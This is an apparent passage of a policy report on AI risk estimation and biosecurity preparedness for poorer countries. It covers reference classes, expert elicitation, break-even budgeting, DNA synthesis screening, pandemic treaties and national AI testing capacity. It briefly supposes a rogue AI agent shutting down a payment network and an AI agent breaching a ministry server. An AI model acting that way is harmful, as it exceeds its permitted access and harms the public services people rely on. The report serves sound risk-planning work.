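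| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference classes | Records of similar past events | A rough frequency | The answer depends on which events count as similar |
| Structured expert elicitation | Specialists in AI and in local conditions | Probabilities with ranges | Experts are scarce and may share the same errors |
| Scenario planning | Workshops and local knowledge | Possible pathways and gaps in plans | It gives no likelihood, and gradual decline is hard to map |
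| System-theoretic process analysis | Time and detailed knowledge of a system | Dangerous interactions between its parts | It gives no likelihood and takes a lot of work |

An analyst using reference classes looks at what usually happened in similar cases and adjusts for what is new about AI. One person with access to public databases can do this, but choosing the cases is difficult. A ministry may find several damaging examples in its country's history if it treats an engineered outbreak as an epidemic, but probably none if it treats it as a biological attack.

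There may be no suitable past cases for estimating the risk of the worst forms of loss of control. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is too unlike past events for anyone to infer its odds from them, and that no theory is good enough to provide those odds. The argument is weaker against estimates of smaller harms. A rogue AI agent shutting down a payment network would be new, but payment networks have failed for other reasons, and those failures give some idea of the damage it would do.

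Structured expert elicitation collects estimates from specialists under fixed rules. They give a range as well as a best guess, and organisers may give more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. Ireri and colleagues worry that Western AI experts would not understand African conditions, so they propose splitting the work. Foreign AI experts would estimate what models can do and how that will change. Local biosecurity specialists, health officials and conflict analysts would estimate how many people might misuse the models, how skilled they are and what would stop a release from causing mass casualties.

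An invented example shows how the two sets of estimates fit together. Local experts think that five groups in the country would each attempt a biological attack once every ten years, or half an attempt a year in total, and that one attempt in 500 would cause critical harm without AI. Foreign experts judge that AI triples this chance. The estimated risk of critical harm is then 0.3% a year (0.5 × 0.002 × 3). This estimate covers only attacks prepared inside the country, so a pandemic that starts abroad would need a separate one.

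The estimate is less precise than it looks because errors in its inputs multiply. If each of the four inputs (the number of groups, their attempts, the chance of success and the effect of AI) were too low by a factor of three, the result would be too low by a factor of 81. Murray and colleagues handle this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random values from each input's range and looking at the spread of results. Errors partly cancel out if they are independent, but experts who have read the same reports may all be wrong in the same direction. In the Boston laboratory trial, for example, specialists greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices.

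The split between the two panels also has a weakness, because how much AI helps depends on who is using it. A foreign expert cannot sensibly say that AI triples the chance of success without knowing whether the local groups include trained biologists, so the panels need to talk. Murray and colleagues have tested their method most extensively on cyberattacks, for which there is more data than for biological attacks or loss of control. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

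In scenario planning, officials imagine several plausible futures and check whether their plans would work in each. Where few people are online, Ireri and colleagues suggest looking for indirect routes to harm, such as AI-generated disinformation that reaches villages by radio or text message. Residents can take part in workshops without an internet connection. *Dark Speculation* proposes that analysts also assign losses and probabilities to each scenario. That would make scenarios more useful to a finance ministry, but the analysts would still need a source for the probabilities, and a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is.

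System-theoretic process analysis treats an accident as a failure of control rather than the failure of a single part. Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system, identify unsafe actions and ask why they might happen. Suppose an AI system ranks disease reports by urgency and an official checks the top ten each day. If the official's connection fails on the day an unusual cluster of cases appears, nobody sees the cluster, even though the AI ranked the reports correctly. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts the method to AI systems, which are harder to analyse because they are opaque and their abilities are uncertain.

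Ireri and colleagues recommend this method for states with weak institutions, since weak oversight is itself a failure of control. But they say it takes many resources and depends on how well the analyst knows the system, and weak states have few analysts with that knowledge. They advise organisations with little money to start with reference classes and simple scenarios, then study in depth only the risks that could cross the threshold. This seems more realistic for most ministries, though a ministry could still use the more demanding method on one or two systems where a failure would be especially dangerous.

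### Putting the estimate into a form ministries use

Many health ministries already have a process that could include these risks. WHO's *Strategic toolkit for assessing risks* (2021) describes a workshop in which officials from several sectors list hazards, judge how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, and place them on a five-by-five grid. They also consider the population's vulnerability and the country's capacity to cope, and record how confident they are in the data. WHO's *Conducting strategic risk assessment for all hazards in countries* reports 75 national and local workshops since 2016.

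The method has users in several regions. Lagos State in Nigeria held a workshop in November 2024, according to UKHSA's *Enhancing Preparedness Through Strategic Risk Assessment*. Bangladesh has adapted the method to infectious hazards, and *STAR-H* is a version for health facilities in the Americas.

Participants could easily exclude an engineered outbreak at the start, because they choose the scenario most likely to require a national response, which for flu would be a natural epidemic. Officials could add a second, more severe scenario to the same entry with little extra time. WHO recommends repeating the exercise every two to three years, or sooner if likelihood, vulnerability or another input changes significantly. The release of an AI model with much stronger biological abilities might be such a change.

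Security ministries are more likely to use the formula in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. AI can increase all three at once. If each rises by half, the risk becomes about 3.4 times as large (1.5³). The categories fit loss of control less well, because poor oversight of an AI system is a vulnerability that can turn the system itself into a threat.

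A finance ministry has to compare the risk with the cost of reducing it. It probably has no reliable estimate of how likely the harm is, but it can use break-even analysis to calculate how likely the harm would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) explains that the US budget office tells agencies to do something similar when they cannot put a monetary value on important benefits or costs. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* applies break-even analysis to a proposed US rule on the documents that travellers must show at land borders.

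### A worked example of break-even analysis

Take the invented country again. Its GDP is $50 billion, so a loss of 5% is $2.5 billion. The health ministry proposes a measure that costs $5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of that loss by a fifth. It breaks even when:

probability × 1/5 × $2.5 billion = $5 million

Solving this equation gives a break-even probability of 1% a year, or roughly 10% over a decade. If the measure also saves $2 million a year on natural outbreaks, the reduced risk of an attack only has to justify the remaining $3 million, and the break-even probability falls to 0.6% a year.

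| Assumption | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1% |
| The measure also saves $2 million a year on natural outbreaks | 0.6% |
| The loss is 10% of GDP | 0.5% |
| The measure reduces the chance by only a tenth | 2% |
| The measure saves $5 million a year on natural outbreaks | None needed |

All of these figures except the last concern how likely the loss is before the ministry acts. That estimate should count every attack the measure could help prevent, including those that don't involve AI, because a laboratory that identifies an engineered virus is useful whether or not a chatbot helped make the virus. This is another reason not to use the amplification test when setting a budget.

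The assumed effect of the measure deserves as much scrutiny as the probability. Ireri and colleagues advise analysts to allow for the chance that a weak state will not act on a risk it has identified. If the ministry pays for the measure but has only an even chance of carrying it out properly, the expected reduction falls from a fifth to a tenth and the break-even probability doubles.

The example also leaves out deaths. Some governments put a monetary value on preventing a death, while others prefer to report deaths separately. If this government were willing to pay $100,000 to prevent one death and expected the attack to kill 3,000 people, the loss would rise by $300 million and the break-even probability would fall from 1% to about 0.9%. The change is small because the assumed economic loss is so large. Counting deaths would change the result much more in an attack that killed many people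 but did less economic damage.

### What to do when nobody knows the probability

Break-even analysis makes the question easier because officials only have to decide whether the probability is above or below 1%, but they may still be unable to do so. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. But if a country has had no such attack in 50 years, and the risk stayed constant, the limit is about 6% a year at 95% confidence. That is far above the 1% break-even point, and most of those years came before AI could have helped an attacker.

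Forecasts do not settle the matter either, because the result of one laboratory trial could change them enough to reverse the ministry's decision. After the Boston trial, the median forecast for a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.2%. If the invented country used that figure, the measure would save $1 million a year on attacks and $2 million on natural outbreaks, less than it costs. At 0.7%, the median when forecasters imagined a trial in which AI helped much more, the total saving would be $5.5 million and the measure would be worth buying. These forecasts are only a rough guide, because they are for an outbreak anywhere in the world, not for a 5% loss in one country.

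Estimates of extreme AI risks differ much more widely. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. He argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance, and gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure "belief" and the higher figure "plausibility".

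He recommends that policymakers still ask experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and that it won't. In the invented country, experts might find enough evidence to support a yearly probability of 0.1% but not enough to rule out 3%. The break-even point of 1% lies between them, so the evidence is not enough to decide whether to buy the measure. If even the higher figure were below 1%, the ministry could reject the measure with more confidence.

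In this approach, belief and plausibility do not always bound the probability, especially when experts disagree, and different ways of combining their views can give very different answers. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts assign 15% and 20% certainty to a catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule gives a combined plausibility of about 4%, and another gives 32%. Lohn acknowledges this shortcoming and sees the main benefit as clearer communication rather than greater accuracy.

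Some measures make sense however likely AI misuse or loss of control is. If a measure's benefits in natural outbreaks justify its cost, a government can adopt it without estimating the risk of engineered ones. Plans to keep hospitals and payments running without outside networks would help after a cyberattack or a cut cable as well as after a loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends policies that remain useful whether AI falls short of expectations, spreads like earlier technologies or develops into systems that people struggle to control. It also advises officials to ask whether evidence that could change their minds would arrive in time to act on it. If it would not, the case is stronger for starting with small steps that the government can later expand or cancel.

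Expensive measures with only one use are much harder to justify. If a programme cost the invented country $50 million a year, worked only against engineered pathogens and cut the risk by the same one-fifth, it would break even only if the probability were 10% a year.

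## Biosecurity measures within a national government's reach

Once a contagious pathogen is spreading, the harm it does depends heavily on how soon health officials notice it, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. Suppose ten people in a city have a new disease and the number of cases doubles every five days. Officials face 160 cases if they notice on day 20 and 2,560 if they notice on day 40. At ten close contacts per patient, that delay raises the number of people to trace from 1,600 to more than 25,000.

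After that, the outcome depends on whether the country has enough health workers, whether its clinics and laboratories have power, and whether it can get vaccines and drugs.

### How prepared health systems are

Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, according to Ireri and colleagues, while WHO's threshold for universal health coverage is 4.45. That threshold is for ordinary care, so an epidemic would make the shortage worse. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity, which they need for vaccine refrigerators, oxygen equipment and laboratories. Generators and solar panels can help individual hospitals, but fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works all or most of the time.

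These are averages for a region that includes both South Africa and South Sudan, and they don't cover Asia or Latin America. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' preparedness for epidemics, is broader. Its average score for 2021 was 38.9 out of 100, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. Of the world's roughly 200 countries, 178 scored below 50 on systems to prevent deliberate biological events, so many rich countries must be among them. The index is five years old and measures capacity rather than performance. The United States ranked first and still had more than a million deaths from COVID-19.

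The main measures open to a government act at different stages of an attack:

| Measure | Stage it acts on | Value in natural outbreaks | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Spread after a release | High | Salaries, transport, laboratory supplies |
| Laboratory safety and research oversight | Materials and laboratory work | Some, through safer handling of samples | Inspectors, training, secure storage |
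| Synthesis screening | Materials | Almost none | Staff time for sellers, delays for buyers |
| Stockpiles and regional manufacturing | Illness and spread after a release | High for general supplies | Purchase, storage, factories |

None of them affects intent, and none stops a chatbot from explaining virology.

### Finding an outbreak early

Surveillance begins when a nurse or doctor reports an unusual illness. A laboratory then identifies the cause, and a field team finds the patients' contacts and asks them to stay apart from others. A delay at any of these steps gives the disease time to spread, so an expensive gene sequencer is of little use if samples take two weeks to reach it.

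Nigeria's response to Ebola in 2014 shows how well a government can contain an outbreak with the public health resources it already has. In July, a man infected with the virus flew from Liberia to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities. The government used staff and an emergency centre from its polio programme to monitor nearly 900 contacts. Twenty people fell ill and eight died, and WHO declared the country free of Ebola in October. The same epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

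Nigeria was also lucky. The traveller was visibly ill when he landed, and Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids, so it is easier to trace than flu. The same staff would have found it much harder to contain a virus that spreads through the air before people feel sick. But the polio centre is good evidence that a team built for one disease can respond quickly to another, and a country would need the same team to respond to an engineered virus.

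AI may ease the shortage of health workers. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Such a tool might prompt a nurse to report an unusual cluster of cases, but it might also miss the cluster, because only about 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries, according to Ireri and colleagues. A health ministry should therefore treat the tool as an extra source of reports and keep its existing reporting channels.

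Surveillance also has to work across borders. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* summarises a panel that said mismatched data standards and conflicting laws hamper this work. The panel proposed agreeing on legal protections for data sharing before an emergency occurs. Governments may also have reasons not to report what they find. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, other countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days. Governments that remember this may hesitate to fund laboratories that could be the first to detect a new variant.

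### Laboratories and risky research

Laboratory biosafety means preventing accidents with dangerous organisms, and laboratory biosecurity means preventing their theft or misuse. Both begin with a list of which laboratories hold which pathogens and who has access to them. A government can then set storage rules, inspect sites, vet staff and require accident reports.

Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, describe how easily an accident goes unreported even in a well-equipped laboratory. In 2016, a graduate student working alone on a chikungunya vaccine at Washington University pricked her finger with a needle. She reported it only after she fell ill and was diagnosed. US laboratories record hundreds of incidents a year. Most are minor, but a 1979 accident at a secret Soviet weapons plant released anthrax that killed seventy people in the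 surrounding city.

Vetting matters because the most dangerous person may already work in the laboratory. Patrick and Barton attribute the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 to Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist with access to some of the world's deadliest pathogens. He already had the materials and the skill, so neither synthesis screening nor limits on chatbots would have hindered him.

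All of these rules can fail in a war. In 2023, armed forces seized Sudan's National Public Health Laboratory in Khartoum, which held live samples of cholera, polio and measles. Power cuts then threatened the systems that kept the samples contained, according to the website Think Global Health. A government that fears a civil war could keep live samples in fewer places, destroy samples it no longer needs, and decide in advance who may move or destroy the rest. These steps cost little, although they can slow research and diagnosis.

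Some research is "dual-use", meaning it could protect people or harm them. Oversight usually means that a committee reviews a risky experiment before it gets money or approval. The committee can ask who will do the work, where and why, which is information a chatbot's filter usually lacks. Oversight would also cover trained scientists like those in Anthropic's cases, for whom AI assistance is most worrying. It would be much weaker where the state itself wants the research, as in the case involving a national toxin programme.

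Foreign funders used to provide some of this oversight through grant conditions. In May 2025, a US executive order paused high-risk research that gives pathogens new abilities and suspended federal funding for such work abroad. A laboratory that finds another sponsor may face less scrutiny than before unless its own government oversees the work.

National law needs to cover privately funded and foreign-funded work as well as state research. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which came out of a dialogue among experts from the United States, China and other countries, advises each government to designate an agency as its technical contact on AI and biology. The agency would link the country's health, security and AI institutions and deal with other governments. This would cost little and give developers somewhere to send urgent warnings. Supporters of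 the recommendations include organisations from India, Guinea and China, but their endorsements do not commit their governments.

### Why synthesis screening needs many countries

Many laboratories order custom DNA online. Gammack’s *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes synthesis screening, a check in which the seller compares each order with known pathogens, toxins and other hazards. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

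Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, wants the law to require screening. Screening costs money, delays some orders and means turning some customers away, so a competitor that skips it can win the sale. Gammack has a commercial interest in a rule that binds his competitors, but the problem he describes is real. Many companies follow a common screening protocol through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but nobody can force the others to.

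The United States has made part of the system compulsory. Under a policy issued on 5 November 2026, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers that check both orders and customers. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, citing the journal *Science*).

The policy has large gaps. It applies only to federally funded researchers in the United States. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it covers new benchtop machines but not those already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from a company. The agency in charge is not guaranteed enough money to do the work. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the system to all other buyers.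 A Senate bill from January 2026 would do so by requiring gene synthesis companies to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

Even a perfect American law would not cover sellers of synthetic DNA in other countries. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 of more than 80% of providers screening orders and 90% of providers identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those did it well, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen company would have a 72% chance of detection (0.8 × 0.9). But an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can order from one of them and face no chance of detection, however good the rest are. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures that keep bad actors from easily working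 out which providers might let an order through.

A rule in Kenya or Peru would bind local sellers and law-abiding local buyers. It would not stop someone who orders from a careless company and works in a third country, and travellers could still bring the resulting disease to Nairobi or Lima. Most of the protection for small countries has to come from rules in the countries where the sellers operate.

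Trade may spread those rules faster than diplomacy. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that companies abroad may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The trade incentive is plausible for large exporters, but it doesn't apply to companies that sell only in their own region.

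A poorer government can still take useful steps at low cost. It can tell public universities and hospitals to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen orders, much as the American policy does, and require licences for benchtop DNA synthesisers. It could also keep a register of recognised laboratories, so that a foreign seller can quickly confirm that a new institute in Kathmandu is genuine. Without some such system, stricter checks could fall hardest on honest scientists in places the sellers don't know. Monrad and colleagues list cheap and easy access for legitimate customers as a condition for success.

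AI may also make screening less reliable. Most systems compare sequences with known threats, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence to look unfamiliar while keeping its dangerous function. Screening will have to assess what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Small countries will probably depend on others to develop that technology.

### Supplies during an emergency

A stockpile shortens the wait for supplies once an outbreak has begun. Masks, gloves, oxygen and common antibiotics are the safest purchases because hospitals can use them against many diseases and use up older stock in routine care before it expires. Vaccines are a riskier purchase because each works against particular pathogens and an engineered strain might evade it.

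Most governments cannot afford to copy the American stockpile. According to Think Global Health, the US president's budget for 2026 proposed $750 million to sustain it, $215 million less than before. The proposed $750 million is nearly as much as São Tomé and Príncipe produces in a year. A small country could instead hold enough to protect its health workers for a few weeks and buy the rest jointly with its neighbours.

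When every country wants the same vaccine, those that make it usually serve themselves first. A factory in the region gives neighbouring countries a better chance of getting doses, but only if the host government agrees beforehand not to block exports. The factory also needs regular orders between emergencies to keep its staff and equipment in use, so health ministries may have to pay more for routine vaccines made there. For most small countries, sharing a regional factory makes much more sense than building their own.

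### Two treaties and a smaller health budget

Manufacturers need a pathogen or its genetic sequence to make a new vaccine, but a country that supplies the sequence has no guarantee of getting the vaccine. The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to address this problem. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025, but countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share pathogens that might cause a pandemic and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

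Negotiators could not finish in time for the May 2026 assembly, and Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that they asked for up to another year. A central dispute is whether users can access the sequences anonymously. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* says developed countries want this. Developing countries would then share their data without knowing which companies had used it, and would have trouble claiming benefits in return.

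In September 2026, the talks on the Pandemic Agreement's Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex covered basic matters such as what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). A bad annex could fix unfair terms in place for decades, but delay would also hurt the countries those terms would harm, because without an annex they have no promise of vaccines. By 13 November, governments had made more progress and were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

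The other treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has only weak provisions for checking compliance. In 2022, its members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group could not adopt its final report in December 2025.

Since then, the group has come closer to agreement. By late August 2026, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, since negotiators tend to leave the hardest passages until last. They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Italy's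 ambassador warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Any recommendations would go to a review conference in 2027.

Poorer countries have a direct interest in one of the remaining disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes and states that want to keep their right to restrict transfers. Strict rules could make it harder to equip laboratories, but loose rules could help buyers who intend harm. Low- and middle-income countries have unusual influence here because Brazil chairs the working group, and Peru, Pakistan, India and South Africa lead or share the lead on parts of the text. Many delegations are short of staff, so a ministry could make some difference by sending one more well-prepared scientist to Geneva.

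Neither treaty pays nurses' salaries. The United States, which had supplied about a fifth of WHO's resources, withdrew its funding, and in 2025 Think Global Health put WHO's shortfall at $2.5 billion. The US president's 2026 budget also proposed cutting direct US spending on health in other countries by 62%, though what Congress spends may differ. WHO was already delaying surveillance work and cutting staff, so a country that relied on foreign money to find outbreaks has to plan for less of it.

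### Biosecurity in national AI strategies

A government could use its national AI strategy to plan for AI-assisted biological misuse, but NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* found no strategy that addressed biosecurity. Of the 141 countries it examined, 27%, or about 38, had a national AI strategy.

The article is undated, but it describes the AI Action Summit in France as upcoming, so NTI must have written it before February 2025. It also refers to the African Union's policy as a draft. The Union launched its AI strategy in August 2024, so the survey is probably older than that. The 27% figure is therefore likely to be more than two years out of date.

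More governments have published strategies since then, but Iluobe and Selvan's reading of African strategies and the legal mapping by Schwab and colleagues both suggest that biology still gets little attention outside the European Union. Neither study covers enough of NTI's 141 countries to update its count, which would require repeating the survey.

The omission matters less if a country deals with the problem in other laws. A microbiologist in Dhaka is more likely to encounter a rule in a research grant or a laboratory licence than in an AI strategy. But the low scores on preventing deliberate biological events suggest that many countries' other laws don't cover the problem either. NTI recommends covering it in both AI strategies and biosecurity policies. If officials have time for only one, the biosecurity policy seems the better choice, because it can bind the laboratory whichever AI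 model its staff use.

### Whether resilience can come in time

Given the timetables, the strategy of making societies resilient before dangerous AI abilities spread looks unlikely to succeed. Open-weight models were recently about four months behind closed ones. The American screening policy alone takes 340 days to phase in, even in a rich country with an established industry. If governments finish the pathogen-sharing annex in May 2027, that will be two years after they adopted the agreement it belongs to, and ratification will only then begin. Training enough nurses to fill a shortage as large as sub-Saharan Africa's would take much longer.

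However, access to a model that can help with biology does not immediately enable someone to carry out an attack. In the Boston trial, almost everyone failed at the laboratory work, with or without AI. Governments therefore probably have more than four months, but nobody knows how much more, and they have less time against trained groups than against novices.

Some measures are also quick. Within a few months, a health ministry could name a technical contact, list the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, change the purchasing rules for universities and decide who takes charge in an outbreak. These steps would cut some of the delay in responding to a warning, though they will not replace missing staff.

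Some countries will also become resilient long before others. An American or Chinese company might judge that society is ready for a powerful model because hospitals and laboratories in its own country could cope with the model's misuse. Hospitals in Malawi might not be ready for another decade, and they would face the same pathogen. Poorer countries don't have to build every defence themselves, since they can easily copy procedures that others develop. Vaccines are harder to share because they need refrigerators and people to give the injections, and the dispute over the annex shows that poorer countries may not even be able to buy them.

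Most low- and middle-income countries are unlikely to become fully resilient before dangerous AI models are released. Late preparation is still worthwhile, because a better laboratory limits the damage from every outbreak after it opens, including those that AI had no part in. But the slow pace of preparation weakens any argument that a dangerous model can be released because everyone will adapt in time.

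### Whether natural outbreaks justify the cost

Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness because they help whether a pandemic is natural or man-made. Modern Diplomacy's *Governing the Unseen* (2026) argues that most states, especially in the Global South, would find AI governance more convincing if it were linked to pandemic preparedness than if it were presented as abstract technological restraint. That link seems like a good way to get a health minister's attention.

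Surveillance also makes economic sense. Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, or about three per country, so a trained response team would rarely go long without work. Reliable power in hospitals likewise saves lives even in years without an epidemic.

But some benefit in natural outbreaks is not enough to justify a new laboratory. A health ministry has to compare it with other things it could fund, such as malaria drugs or midwives' salaries. Even if the laboratory would save many lives, the alternatives might save more. In that case, the added protection against engineered outbreaks has to make up the difference, as in the earlier break-even example. Governments may also undervalue surveillance because part of the benefit goes to neighbouring countries, which is a good reason for those neighbours or donors to share the cost.

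The argument from natural outbreaks hardly applies to synthesis screening, because natural outbreaks do not start with synthetic DNA. It applies only partly to the oversight of dual-use research, which mainly helps prevent accidents and deliberate misuse. A government that funded only the measures justified by natural outbreaks would therefore leave out two of the few that act before a pathogen is released. The simplest versions of these two measures are a purchasing rule and a review committee, which cost so little that even a small reduction in risk could justify them.

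## National capacity to test, buy and oversee AI systems

The government of a country with no frontier AI company still has to decide whether its hospitals, schools and tax offices should use frontier models. Most of the evidence about these models comes from their developers. The government therefore needs people who can read that evidence, notice what it leaves out and run a few tests of their own, which takes far fewer resources than running a national laboratory.

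Horizon1000, a Gates Foundation and OpenAI project for African clinics, will start in Rwanda and aims to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028. Capital FM's *Rwanda Pioneers Africa’s First AI Partnership with OpenAI and Gates Foundation* (2026) lists support for clinical decisions, patient intake, referrals and paperwork among the planned uses. OpenAI will supply the technology and the foundation will deal with governments, according to Nairametrics' *Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, OpenAI to deploy AI* (2026). A health ministry may therefore have no contract with OpenAI itself.

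### The smallest workable arrangement

A country probably needs at least one named official, a small group of experts and a link to the national computer emergency team. The official would keep a list of the public services that use AI and the models they use, and would receive warnings from developers. In a small country, the official could also be the government's technical contact on AI and biology. A deputy needs to know the job too, or the country could lose most of its capacity when one person leaves.

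The experts should concentrate on highly capable AI, as Abungu and colleagues recommend, because a general committee could easily spend all its time on data protection and jobs. Four or five part-time members would be enough at first, perhaps including a computer scientist, a microbiologist, a doctor and a procurement lawyer. When a developer released a model with stronger biological abilities, the members would read its safety report and tell the health minister whether anything needed to change.

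Computer emergency teams already handle attacks on government networks, so they know how to preserve records and check whether a warning is genuine. Segun and colleagues note that Africa has such teams but that none hosts an AI safety office. If an AI agent got into a ministry's server, the team could secure the logs while an official contacted the developer. This would require only an agreed procedure and an occasional exercise, but many governments lack even those. In the World Internet Conference report's sample of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

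### A national institute or a shared one

A national AI safety institute needs specialists whom many countries lack. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023. India announced a safety institute in January 2025 that spreads its work among universities and other existing institutions instead of building one central laboratory. That suits a country with many strong computer science departments, but Malawi or Honduras would have few such departments to share the work. Kenya has no institute, yet Segun and colleagues describe it as the only African member of the international network of safety institutes, so a country can take part in this work before it has an institute of its own.

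| Arrangement | Staff | Cost | Likely access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, expert group and emergency team | One or two full-time, a few part-time | A few salaries and small testing fees | Public services and open-weight models |
| National institute | Dozens of specialists for a full programme | Tens of millions of dollars for one on the British scale | Unreleased models, if developers agree |
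| Shared regional institute | A core team and staff on loan from members | Shared, though the proposal for Africa gives no budget | Unreleased models, with more bargaining power than one small state |

The staff numbers are rough guesses, and access to models may matter more than staff or money. Anyone can pay to test the public version of a model, which is enough to find translation errors. Testers need the developer's cooperation to find out what the model could do without its safeguards. A developer has little reason to make separate arrangements with 100 small governments, but a regional institute would give the developer a single partner. However, the institute's members would have to agree on what to test, and a ministry with an urgent question might wait months for its turn.

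Most governments could afford the fees for testing AI models, so the shortage of people who can design a good test is probably the bigger obstacle. At $10 per million tokens of output, a project needing 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) would cost $500, plus fees for input and repeated runs. Ireri and colleagues, who give this price, estimate that such a project could cost $6,000 a month, but that amount would cover the output fees for a year of monthly tests. Running open-weight models locally costs more at the start, about $4,500 to $9,000 for equipment that can handle a medium-sized model and $40,000 to $300,000 or more for the largest.

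### The proposed African institute

Segun and colleagues' figure of 26.8% comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, in which 11 of 41 African countries showed activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. A country counted if there was evidence of a government framework, a government action or work by an organisation outside government. Only Kenya had all three. A single charity's project could therefore qualify a country, so the figure probably overstates how many governments could test an AI system. The data are also old, collected between November 2021 and November 2023.

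In August 2025, Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI Safety Institute that would test locally developed models, study large-scale risks and advise governments. They also want it to have enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, which would be difficult on a continent with less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. Their wider plan includes safety tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual African Union forum. They do not say how many people the institute would employ or who would pay for it.

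No continental institute has opened since then, but two smaller centres have taken up parts of the idea. In September 2025, the University of Cape Town launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance, where several of Segun's co-authors work. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) reports that the hub will spend three years on research, training and policy. The hub belongs to a programme funded by Britain and Canada and plans to make risk-detection tools in several African languages, according to *UK Backs New AI Projects in Africa*. Some of the hub's researchers helped write the paper by Ireri and colleagues.

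The other centre opened in Eswatini on 27 October 2026, as a partnership between the national standards authority and the company AICE Africa. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* describes a proposed laboratory that would test AI systems under African conditions, but the centre will begin by modernising the standards authority. It may certify AI systems later, once it has accreditation, qualified staff and tested methods. One of the standards it plans to use, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate based on it alone would not show that a model refuses to help with a biological weapon.

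The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* adds that the laboratory would develop shared assessment methods and a baseline report for African regulators. These could save other countries work even if they never send a system to Eswatini for testing. Neither centre is known to have access to unreleased frontier models. The African Union's review of its AI strategy, due in 2027 according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*, may be the next chance to give one of them a continental role.

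### Why a test passed elsewhere may not hold

A developer might test a clinical assistant with typed English questions, a stable internet connection and a doctor who reviews each answer. A nurse in a rural Rwandan clinic might mix Kinyarwanda and French, lose the connection halfway through an answer and have 40 patients waiting. The developer's test would be weak evidence of how well the same model works in that clinic. Ireri and colleagues call this the portability problem, and want tests to include mixed languages, unreliable connections and the amount of checking that staff can realistically do.

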